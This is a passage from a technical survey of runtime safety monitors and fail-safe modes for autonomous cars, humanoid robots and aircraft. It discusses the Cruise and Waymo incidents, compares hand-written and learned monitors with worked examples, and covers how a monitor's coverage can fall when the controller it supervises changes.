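Hard braking is not always the safest choice either. Ferreira and colleagues warn that it may be unsafe on a motorway. Suppose another car follows 20 m behind at the same speed, and its driver reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). If the first car brakes gently instead, the second stays at least 14 m behind. The monitor therefore needs the distance to the car behind as well as the gap ahead.

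Switching to a simpler controller avoids stopping in traffic, but that controller must still locate obstacles. Ferreira and colleagues point out that such a controller is often hard to design without machine learning. If it uses the same camera network as the main controller, an error in the estimated gap affects both.

### Safe stopping for humanoid robots

A robot arm bolted to the floor can stop when someone cuts its power, but a humanoid robot would fall over. Its emergency stop needs a controller that keeps it balanced and brings it to a stable standing posture. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether such a stop would succeed. They define the value of a state x as

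$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches the standing posture in time and without harm} \mid \text{the stop starts in } x)$$

Harm includes falls, collisions and movements beyond the joints' limits. A state is stoppable if V_stop(x) is at least α, a threshold the engineers choose.

The robot, a Unitree G1, had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another place and release it. The stopping policy had no information about the surroundings during training. In most failed stops, the robot's legs stood still but its upper body hit something. The predicted danger was therefore highest while the robot picked up or put down the object, and low while it walked.

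The researchers labelled each state by copying it into a simulator, running the stopping policy and recording whether the stop succeeded. A network trained on many of these yes-or-no results can estimate how often stops succeed from similar states.

Most states are easy to classify, so labelling them at regular intervals wastes simulations. The researchers' method, PRISM, starts with three runs of the task and adds three more in each round. It labels many states in the parts of a run where the current network tends to make errors, and few elsewhere. They compared it with uniform sampling:

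| Test | Sampling | Runs of the task | Labelled states | Stoppable states accepted | Unstoppable states rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation | uniform | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation | uniform | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot | uniform | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
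| Real robot | uniform | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, PRISM came close to the best result with about 40 per cent fewer labels. With roughly equal numbers of labels, it caught more unstoppable states than uniform sampling, but its labels came from 54 runs, compared with 30 for uniform sampling. The researchers did not test uniform sampling with 7,300 labels spread over 54 runs, so the improvement may come partly from the greater variety of runs.

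The test on the real robot covered only five runs of the task. PRISM rejected more unstoppable states than the other methods, but it also rejected 30 per cent of the stoppable ones, so it may simply have been more cautious. The researchers labelled the real robot's recorded states by replaying them in the simulator and simulating the stops, so the results do not show how often the real robot would have stopped safely.

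Small changes to the threshold had a large effect in simulation:

| Threshold | Stoppable states accepted | Unstoppable states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.51 | 88.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.53 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| 0.57 | 98.9% | 81.5% |

Here a lower threshold is more cautious, the opposite of α in the definition, so these values probably apply to a danger score. More than a third of the stoppable states scored between 0.47 and 0.57. But the researchers say that stopping from a given state has nearly the same outcome each time, so the true probabilities should mostly be close to 0 or 1. The score is evidently not a calibrated probability, possibly because the training gives extra weight to the rarer class, which shifts the score away from the true success rate.

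Sun and colleagues argue that catching over 99 per cent of unstoppable states meets the risk reduction required by SIL 2, an industrial safety level. But that percentage is a share of simulated states, and a safety level applies to the complete safety function, including its sensors and hardware. When set to catch that many unstoppable states, the monitor also rejects 38 per cent of stoppable ones.

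The monitor also missed more unstoppable states, 25 per cent instead of 11, when the researchers raised the simulated floor's friction above the training range. They explain that the robot tipped over because its feet could no longer slip slightly during a sudden stop. A car, however, stops more easily with more grip.

Sun and colleagues propose triggering the stop when V_stop(x) falls below α, but have not yet connected the monitor to the robot's switching logic. If α is too low, the robot begins the stop when the stop is already likely to fail. A higher α triggers the stop earlier, but about 28 per cent of the uniformly sampled states were unstoppable, many of them around the pick-up and release that the task requires. A monitor that kept the robot out of all these states could prevent it from completing the task. Sun and colleagues suggest improving the stopping policy or adding a recovery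 policy that first moves the robot into a stoppable state, for example by moving its arm clear of the cart.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi made a successful fail-safe stop but then began another manoeuvre, which contributed to her injuries. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem determined whether the car stayed where it was after a crash or pulled over out of traffic, depending on the other road users, the point of impact and the apparent severity.

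Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | It hits her at about 30 km/h and classifies the collision as a side impact |
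| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip caused by the pedestrian's legs triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car finally stops |

The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 m, at up to 12 km/h. According to Koopman, it might have continued for up to 30 m if wheel slip had not stopped it.

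The reports show that the car could have avoided the collision by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane, although Cruise described the collision as unavoidable. The braking command came about half a second after the pedestrian entered the lane.

The car should have stayed where it was after the impact, but it pulled over because it had misclassified the collision. The consultants that Cruise hired also found that a map error contributed, because it kept the car from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane. The fail-safe mode relied on an accurate picture of the surroundings, which the car no longer had.

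The industry calls the intended end state of such manoeuvres a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this name overstates the safety of the state, which is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He recommends that after a collision a car stay still until it has located all nearby pedestrians, including anyone underneath it, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. He suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the decision to make the car pull over so quickly.

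Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In its recall notice, the US road safety regulator NHTSA described the hazard as additional movement after a crash, which can worsen injuries or cause another collision. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would mean once every three and a half months to three years. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary in the October crash.

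### Robotaxis that stopped and waited for help

Staying put can be dangerous too. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the staff do not drive the car but can send it a signal about the safest action.

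Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reported that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes.

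Handing control to a person can work for one car but fail when many cars in a fleet request it at once. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a person. The success of the fail-safe mode then depends on how many other cars need it at the same time, which a car can't detect with its own sensors.

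Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park. It also announced a software update that gives the cars data on power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it removes some human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution. Even if all 7,000 crossings had been harmless and made without human help, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 2,300 crossings, at 95 per cent confidence. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, instead called for backup remote operations.

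Robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu caused a similar disruption in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police attributed it to a "system failure", and a traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters (2026). The cars stopped in the middle of roads, and some passengers could not continue their journeys for hours. Police reported no injuries, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind. The cause was still under investigation the next day.

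A stopped car also needs enough energy to drive away. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that some Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The automatic ground collision avoidance system in fighter aircraft, Auto GCAS, has a more clearly defined task. Its fail-safe mode is always to roll the aircraft upright and pull up, so engineers can calculate the last safe moment to start. In a simplified model, an aircraft dives at speed v and angle θ, takes time t to roll and then pulls up with acceleration a. Before it stops descending, it loses the height

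$$h = vt\sin\theta + \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost during the pull-up. At 200 m/s, with a one-second roll and an acceleration of 40 m/s², the aircraft needs about 234 m of height in a 30-degree dive and 673 m in a 60-degree dive. Over hills, the monitor must also compare the predicted path with a map of the terrain.

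The monitor can wait until the remaining height is only slightly more than the aircraft needs to recover. Switching this late leaves the pilot free to fly low and avoids many false alarms. If damage or low speed reduces the available acceleration, the recovery has to start higher. A car can rarely rely on one manoeuvre in this way. The ground does not move, and an aircraft that climbs away from it is out of this particular danger, whereas a car that stops or pulls over may obstruct or hit someone.

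### Returning control to the learned component

The neural Simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues, described by Ferreira and colleagues, applies the Simplex switch to a neural network. A design that also switches back needs a rule for when to return control to the network. Returning it as soon as the network's next action would be safe can make the system switch back and forth.

Suppose a network on the braking grid always tries to accelerate, starting from gap 5 at speed 1. The monitor accepts an action if full braking can still prevent a crash afterwards:

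| Step | State if the car accelerates | Monitor's decision | Actual new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gap 3, speed 2 | accept | gap 3, speed 2 |
| 2 | gap 0, speed 3 | brake | gap 2, speed 1 |
| 3 | gap 0, speed 2 | brake | gap 2, speed 0 |
| 4 | gap 1, speed 1 | accept | gap 1, speed 1 |
| 5 | crash | brake | gap 1, speed 0 |
| 6 | gap 0, speed 1 | accept | gap 0, speed 1 |
| 7 | crash | brake | gap 0, speed 0 |

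The car never crashes, but control switches five times as it lurches towards the obstacle. A stricter condition for returning prevents this. If the network gets control back only when the gap is at least three cells larger than full braking requires, the car stops at gap 2 and stays there until the obstacle moves away. Engineers call this difference between the conditions for switching to the fail-safe mode and returning from it hysteresis. It also prevents small measurement errors near the boundary from causing repeated switches, as long as it is larger than the errors.

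Reaction time is another reason for a stricter condition. Suppose a car at 20 m/s starts its fail-safe response 50 m from an obstacle. When it has slowed to 15 m/s, the gap is 22.5 m, which is exactly its braking distance. If the network takes over again and holds that speed, the monitor takes another 0.5 s to restore braking, during which the car travels 7.5 m. The car then hits the obstacle at √(225 − 2·5·15) ≈ 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h. The monitor can safely return control at 15 m/s only if the gap is at least 30 m.

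The gap alone is not enough if the cause of the switch persists. A car that stops because fog has blinded its camera has plenty of room once the road ahead is clear of obstacles, but the camera still cannot see through the fog. The monitor should also check that the original trigger has been absent for some time. After a collision, Koopman's recommendation would also require checking that nobody is under or near the car.

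Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a failure can also leave a robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan. For example, a humanoid that has stopped while holding an object may need a new plan before the monitor returns control.

A stricter return rule makes each false alarm interrupt normal driving for longer. With six false alarms an hour, a car that returns to normal after 10 seconds loses one minute of normal driving per hour. If a remote operator has to release the car and takes five minutes each time, the car loses 30 minutes.

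## Hand-written and learned monitors tested on the same system

A fair comparison of hand-written and learned monitors needs to test them on the same system against the same faults, because error rates from separate experiments also reflect differences in the systems, hazards and test data. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues made such a comparison on an artificial pancreas and on a car's adaptive cruise control in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*.

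An artificial pancreas is a device for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures blood glucose, and a controller sends a pump commands that set the insulin dose. The monitor checks each command before the pump carries it out. OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance program, accelerates and brakes a car to keep its distance from the one ahead.

The researchers caused unsafe commands by changing values inside the controllers, for example setting them to zero or freezing them. They assumed that the monitor receives correct sensor readings. The experiment therefore tests how well monitors catch unsafe commands, but not how well they work when a neural network misreads a camera image.

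### Rules with unknown numbers

The hazard analysis starts from accidents and works back to commands. For the artificial pancreas, the accidents are the complications of low and high blood glucose, and the hazards that lead to them are too much and too little insulin. For the car, the hazards are getting too close to the car ahead and stopping for no reason, which may cause a rear-end collision.

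People then choose the variables that matter. For the artificial pancreas, these are blood glucose, the insulin still active in the body, and how fast each is changing. Software can do the last two steps, which are to list every combination of situation and command and to mark those that could lead to a hazard. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) use a similar analysis for emergency braking in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*. They place separate monitors on the sensor data, the communication network and the controller, because a failure can start in any of the three.

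Zhou and colleagues ended up with twelve rules for the pancreas and six for the car. They wrote them in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. One of the car's rules is

$$G_{[t_0,t_e]}\big(HWT<\beta \,\wedge\, RS>0 \,\wedge\, RS'>0 \,\wedge\, \neg\text{brake} \;\Rightarrow\; F_{[0,T]}\,H\big)$$

HWT is the headway time, the gap divided by the car's speed. RS is the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, RS′ is the rate at which RS is changing, and H is the hazard. G means that the statement holds throughout the run, and F means that the hazard follows within time T. The rule means that if the headway is short, the car is closing faster and faster, and the controller is not braking, a hazard will follow within time T. The rule does not give a threshold for a short headway.

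In SMOF, engineers choose such limits themselves. Here a program learns β from simulated runs in which a fault led to a hazard. For each run, it calculates a margin r, which for this rule is β minus the headway time. If r is negative, the rule misses the hazard. If r is large, the rule probably rejects many harmless situations too. The group's earlier study, *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), minimises the average of

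$$e^{-r}+r-\frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}$$

The loss is 5.4 at a margin of −2 but only 1.2 at a margin of 2, and it is lowest at a margin of about 0.5. The program therefore sets the threshold just wide enough to include the recorded hazards. The learned headway thresholds were between 2 and 3 seconds.

The same rules can also guide a neural network. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty to the network's usual training error:

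$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{ex}}+w\,|y-I|$$

loss_ex is the usual error, y is the network's output, and I is 1 if any rule classifies the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets how strongly the rules influence training. These rules use the original thresholds, not the learned ones.

### Eight monitors compared

The researchers compared these two hybrids with several other monitors. One followed medical guidelines and raised an alarm if, for example, blood glucose left the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. Another used a formula to predict the effect of the next command. For the car, it raised an alarm if the car would brake at 3 m/s² for at least one second. A third used the written rules without learned thresholds.

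The other two were ordinary neural networks trained on the simulated runs. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) received values averaged over a short period, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) received the sequence of values, which covered 30 minutes for the pancreas and one second for the car.

The artificial pancreas tests used two patient simulators, Glucosym and UVA-Padova, each with a different controller and 8,820 runs. The car tests had 4,800 runs. Between 34 and 40 per cent of the injected faults led to a hazard. In the table, a hazard counts as missed if no alarm came within a set period before it. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless samples that raised an alarm.

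| Monitor | Glucosym: missed | Glucosym: false alarms | UVA-Padova: missed | UVA-Padova: false alarms | Car: missed | Car: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 32% | 2% | <1% | 7% | – | – |
| Predictive model | 34% | 2% | 2% | <1% | 90% | 1% |
| Rules, original thresholds | 30% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 29% |
| Rules, learned thresholds | 2% | 1% | 3% | <1% | 5% | <1% |
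| MLP | 7% | 2% | 56% | <1% | 11% | 1% |
| LSTM | 6% | 4% | 6% | <1% | <1% | 1% |
| MLP trained with the rules | 5% | 2% | 27% | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| LSTM trained with the rules | 23% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The rules with learned thresholds were the most consistent. On the car, learning the thresholds reduced false alarms from 29 per cent to less than 1 per cent and halved the misses. The LSTM did even better on the car but missed more hazards in both pancreas tests. Training the networks with the rules halved the MLP's misses with the UVA-Padova simulator but nearly quadrupled the LSTM's misses with Glucosym.

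Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 4.7 times in the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. That figure comes from the car, where the predictive model scored 0.17 and the rules with learned thresholds scored 0.97. The LSTM scored 0.99. The predictive model was a weak baseline for the car. It raises an alarm only when there is hard braking, so it probably gives none when a fault keeps the controller from braking.

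Even a low false alarm rate can mean many false alarms for a user, because the monitors check so often. The pancreas monitor checks every five minutes, so a rate of 1 per cent means about three false alarms a day. The car's monitor checks five times a second, so the same rate would mean 180 an hour. The researchers also divided each run into the parts before and after the fault and scored each part as a whole. Scored this way, the rules with learned thresholds raised false alarms in 10 per cent of the harmless parts with Glucosym, 6 per cent with UVA-Padova and 4 per cent with the car.

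### Warning time and prevented harm

For the pancreas, the rules with learned thresholds gave an average warning of about 100 minutes. Injected insulin has its greatest effect after 60 to 90 minutes, so a much later warning could leave too little time for a dose change to work. For the car, the average warning was 2 to 3 seconds. The neural networks' warning times varied more, and the guidelines and predictive models did worst. For the car, the predictive model's alarm came, on average, after the hazard had occurred.

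Zhou and colleagues assume that an alarm prompts the driver to take over. Two or three seconds of warning may be enough for automatic braking, since a car at a constant 20 m/s covers its 50 m stopping distance in 2.5 seconds. That is too little time for a driver who needs five seconds to take control.

The researchers also trained a network to estimate how much time remained before a hazard. Its average error was 45 minutes for the pancreas and 0.12 seconds for the car. Discarding alarms for hazards that seemed a long time off reduced false alarms by 44 to 62 per cent, but it can also discard correct early warnings.

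The comparison does not measure how many hazards each monitor would have prevented. The 2021 study connected its monitor to an intervention that stopped insulin delivery when there was too much insulin and gave a fixed maximum dose when there was too little. It reports that this prevented hazards in 54 per cent of cases. The fixed dose allowed a fair comparison between monitors, but a dose suited to the patient's condition might prevent more hazards. It would also reduce the danger of false alarms, because a maximum dose given in response to one can cause low blood glucose.

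### Written and learned limits for finding a runway

The runway test by Dario and colleagues also compares a written rule with learned monitors. The written limits on position and angles caught 23 per cent of the network's wrong outputs and rejected 20 per cent of the correct ones. The limits learned from image properties did about as well, at 20 and 19 per cent, while those learned from network activity caught 20 per cent of the wrong outputs and rejected only 8 per cent of the correct ones. The written rule was incomplete because the operational design domain also required clear daylight and good weather, and the data contained no weather measurements for a monitor to check. The test used separate images, so it did not measure warning times or how many bad landings a monitor would have prevented.

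Neither comparison includes a hazard map learned by an exploring agent. Nakamura and colleagues compared such a map with an exact calculation, but not with hand-written rules. The closest match is the pair of ordinary networks, which also learned from simulated failures, but those failures came from faults in a working controller rather than from an agent trying out actions. A network's label for a command also depended on what the faulty controller did next, much as an exploring agent's later driving affects the labels in its map.

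### Scoring the effect on the whole system

All the figures so far count correct and incorrect alarms. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring what happens to the system instead. They give each outcome a safety score S and a mission score M, and average the differences over all test situations:

$$\text{safety gain}=\overline{S_{\text{with}}-S_{\text{without}}}$$

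$$\text{residual hazard}=\overline{S_{\text{perfect}}-S_{\text{with}}}$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\overline{M_{\text{without}}-M_{\text{with}}}$$

"With" and "without" refer to the monitor, and "perfect" refers to a system whose perception makes no errors. Dario and colleagues used a simplified version that counts images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a learned monitor based on fuzzy logic, which allows values between true and false.

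Suppose a car approaches an obstacle 100 times and, without a monitor, crashes in 10 of them. A crash has a safety score of −1, and every other outcome scores 0. An unnecessary stop lowers the mission score by one. Monitor A rejects 90 per cent of the images in which the network is wrong, but its first alarm comes too late for braking to help in five of the ten dangerous approaches. Monitor B rejects only 30 per cent of these images, but its first alarm comes in time in nine of the ten.

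| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong images rejected | 90% | 30% |
| Crashes prevented | 5 | 9 |
| Unnecessary stops | 4 | 9 |
| Safety gain | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Residual hazard | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Availability cost | 0.04 | 0.09 |

For both monitors, the safety gain and the residual hazard add up to 0.10, the hazard without a monitor. Monitor B prevents four more crashes than monitor A but causes five more unnecessary stops. Monitor A looks far better if we count images instead.

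Guerin and colleagues found a similar difference in a simulated test. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers added smoke, sun flare and other effects to the camera images. A simple monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly.

| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
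| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the detection errors but prevented only half of the accidents (about four of eight in 53 runs). It also cut driving time by 80 per cent. Each run ended as soon as the monitor stopped the car, so one false alarm eliminated all the driving that would have followed. A rule for returning control could reduce this loss considerably. The test also assumed that the car stops instantly, so a real car might have avoided fewer accidents.

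In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing place from a picture. The monitor rejected places that seemed to contain roads or buildings. It removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when the researchers scored individual landing places, but only about a third when they scored the place the drone finally chose. If the monitor rejects a good place, the drone may have to land in a worse one, so a false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability.

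### Coverage, labour and new conditions

A written rule covers only the hazards its authors thought of and the quantities the monitor can measure. The weather in the runway test shows the second limit. A learned monitor can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, which may be why the LSTM missed fewer hazards on the car than the rules did. But it still needs examples of hazards to learn from. Thresholds learned only from fault-free pancreas runs missed 27 per cent of hazards, compared with 2 per cent for thresholds learned from runs with faults.

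A doctor can read and check a rule that forbids keeping the insulin rate unchanged when glucose is low and falling and a lot of insulin is still active. Zhou and colleagues say that training a network with the rules makes it more transparent, but the penalty only encourages the network to agree with them, so an engineer still has to test whether it obeys a particular rule. The rules also run faster. On the car, each check takes 2.6 microseconds, compared with about 16 milliseconds for the MLP. At 20 m/s, the car travels about 30 cm in 16 milliseconds, so this difference matters less than the warning time.

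Experts must analyse hazards and choose variables to write the rules, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a complete set may be hard to write for a very complex system. Fitting the rules' thresholds takes little computing time (0.02 seconds in a preliminary test with 50 runs). The networks need a large and fairly balanced collection of safe and unsafe examples.

Thresholds need to be refitted for new conditions even when the form of the rules stays the same. Patients respond to insulin very differently, and the share of faults that led to a hazard ranged from 7 to 92 per cent across ten patients. Thresholds fitted to each patient missed practically no hazards and had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When thresholds were learned from 70 per cent of the patients and tested on the others, both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate were 8 per cent. Fitting thresholds to a real person is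 difficult because nobody can deliberately give a patient dangerous doses to collect examples, so engineers would have to simulate that patient first.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their two hybrids on records from 168 people who had used an artificial pancreas for six months. The F1 scores were 0.86 for the rules and 0.85 for the networks. In simulation, the rules had scored 0.96 and 0.97, but the simulated patients neither ate nor exercised during a run. Both hybrids learned from earlier parts of the same patients' records, so these scores do not show how well the hybrids would work for new patients.

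Outside the labelled region, a rule at least behaves predictably. A headway of one second is below a threshold of two seconds whether or not the training runs included it. Zhou and colleagues tested this robustness by simulating an attacker who knew the rules and acted only when none applied. These attacks caused no hazards with the learned thresholds, but some succeeded with headway thresholds below one second. An attacker who found a dangerous situation missing from the rules could also succeed. Engineers have no similar way to predict where a network will fail. The crash prediction network, for example, missed far more hazards in rain than in clear weather.

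### People write the form and data set the numbers

The braking example shows what each part of a hybrid rule contributes. Suppose engineers test a car only at 20 m/s on a dry road. The car crashes when the monitor reacts at a gap of 48 m and stops in time when it reacts at 52 m. The engineers could write a rule that compares headway time with a threshold, and learn that the threshold is 52/20 = 2.6 seconds. Or they could use the stopping distance, vt + v²/(2a), with the known delay of 0.5 seconds, and learn from the same runs that the deceleration a is about 4.8 m/s².

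| Speed | Gap needed | Headway rule | Stopping-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 26 m | 16 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 52 m | 52 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 78 m | 110 m |

Both rules fit the data equally well at 20 m/s. At 30 m/s, the headway rule reacts 27 m too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s, or 59 km/h. The stopping-distance rule works at speeds the engineers never tested because it accounts for how braking distance grows with speed.

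More data would reveal the headway rule's error at 30 m/s, but no single threshold could correct it without causing false alarms at lower speeds. A threshold long enough for 30 m/s would make a car travelling at 10 m/s brake 35 m from an obstacle, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. With the stopping-distance rule, adapting the monitor to a wet road requires learning only one new number, provided the monitor can detect that the road is wet.

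## Evidence that a learned monitor can be relied on

Engineers can check a stopping-distance rule line by line, but they cannot do this with a neural network. A common objection to learned monitors is that they have the same weaknesses as the components they supervise. The argument has four steps:

1. Tests cannot show that a neural network will behave well on every input it may receive.
2. A learned monitor is usually a neural network too, so tests cannot show this for the monitor either.
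3. The monitor and the component tend to fail on the same inputs.
4. The monitor is therefore likely to fail just when the system needs it, so it adds little safety.

The claim about neural networks in general has good support. Their failures are so easy to find that Bensalem and colleagues doubt a perfect network exists for any real application.

This also applies to a learned monitor, although its task is easier than a driving network's because it only has to accept or reject an action, not choose the right one. It can reject whenever it is uncertain, but this causes more false alarms.

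Whether a learned monitor and the component it checks fail on the same inputs depends on their design. Even if they often do, the monitor can still be useful, because one that misses half of the component's failures catches the other half. But shared failures undermine the usual calculation of their combined safety, which assumes that they fail independently.

### Why shared failures matter

If the fail-safe mode always works when the monitor triggers it, the probability of an accident is

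$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{component fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{component fails})$$

The last factor is the monitor's miss rate among the component's failures. Suppose the component fails in one hazardous situation in 1,000, and the monitor misses one hazardous situation in 100. If their failures are independent, one hazardous situation in 100,000 ends in an accident. If the monitor instead misses half of the component's failures, one in 2,000 does, which is 50 times as many.

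A test of the monitor alone would not reveal the difference. The table shows 100,000 hazardous situations, and the monitor misses 1,000 of them in both cases:

| | Situations | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component copes by itself | 99,900 | 999 | 950 |
| Component fails | 100 | 1 | 50 |

Failures can coincide even if the two networks have different designs and training data. Suppose that one hazardous situation in 100 occurs in fog. The component fails in a tenth of the foggy situations and never in clear weather. The monitor misses half of the hazards in fog and 0.5 per cent of those in clear weather. As before, the component fails in one situation in 1,000 overall, the monitor misses about one hazard in 100, and accidents occur in one situation in 2,000.

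Better training can remove only some of these shared failures. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts. The first comes from imperfect training and the second from the limits of the network's design. The third, called the Bayes error, comes from inputs that do not determine the right answer. If fog hides a lorry completely, the camera image is the same whether or not the lorry is there. A monitor that receives only this image must either reject all such images or accept them all.

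### A better controller with a less effective monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied what happens to a monitor when the component it supervises improves. In the CARLA simulator, a single network trained by reinforcement learning handled everything from perception to control of the car. The monitor, which was not learned, compared two consecutive scans from a lidar, a laser scanner that the controller did not use, to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object. If the car came too close for its speed, the monitor triggered emergency braking.

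The researchers saved the controller at five stages of its training. They tested each version on 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. Each trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The researchers then replayed the same trips with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Any earlier alarm counted as false and had no effect, because slowing the car early could have kept it from ever meeting the hazard being tested. They measured the monitor's coverage, the share of the controller's crashes that it prevented.

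The table compares the controllers from the second and fifth stages, which were the two safest without a monitor:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
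| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the later controller crashed less often without the monitor than the earlier one did, but more often with it. In normal traffic, the increase with the monitor is small enough to be due to chance, but with twice as many vehicles it was 18 per cent. Averaged over all traffic levels, the later controller had 0.174 crashes per kilometre with the monitor. Engineers who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low.

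Terrosi and colleagues explain that the controller learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and the remaining hazards were harder for the monitor. Suppose a monitor prevents 90 per cent of crashes from easy hazards, such as a parked car straight ahead, and 20 per cent from hard ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out at the last moment:

| Controller | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Crashes with the monitor | Coverage |
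|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before more training | 80 | 20 | 24 | 76% |
| Fewer easy hazards | 20 | 20 | 18 | 55% |
| Fewer easy hazards, more hard ones | 20 | 30 | 26 | 48% |

Removing easy hazards lowers coverage but cannot increase the number of crashes. Crashes increase only if the controller also gets into more hazards that the monitor handles badly. In the last row, the controller causes half as many hazards as before, but the car crashes more often.

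The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the controller, and the fifth version with the monitor was safer than the first at every level of traffic. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about once every three kilometres, far more often than any car on the road. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does.

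The replay method also left out accidents caused by false alarms. A controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that cause the monitor to brake hard in front of other traffic.

This monitor used written rules and its own sensor, so machine learning in the monitor did not cause its loss of coverage. Any monitor can lose coverage if the component it supervises changes.

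### What engineers can prove and what they must measure

A model checker can prove that a written rule keeps the system safe if the sensors are correct and the model fits the real system. A safe set computed from equations provides similar evidence under similar conditions. In the lidar experiment, however, the rule stayed the same while its coverage fell from 76 to 57 per cent in normal traffic. Engineers have to test a rule with the actual component to find out how many accidents it prevents in practice.

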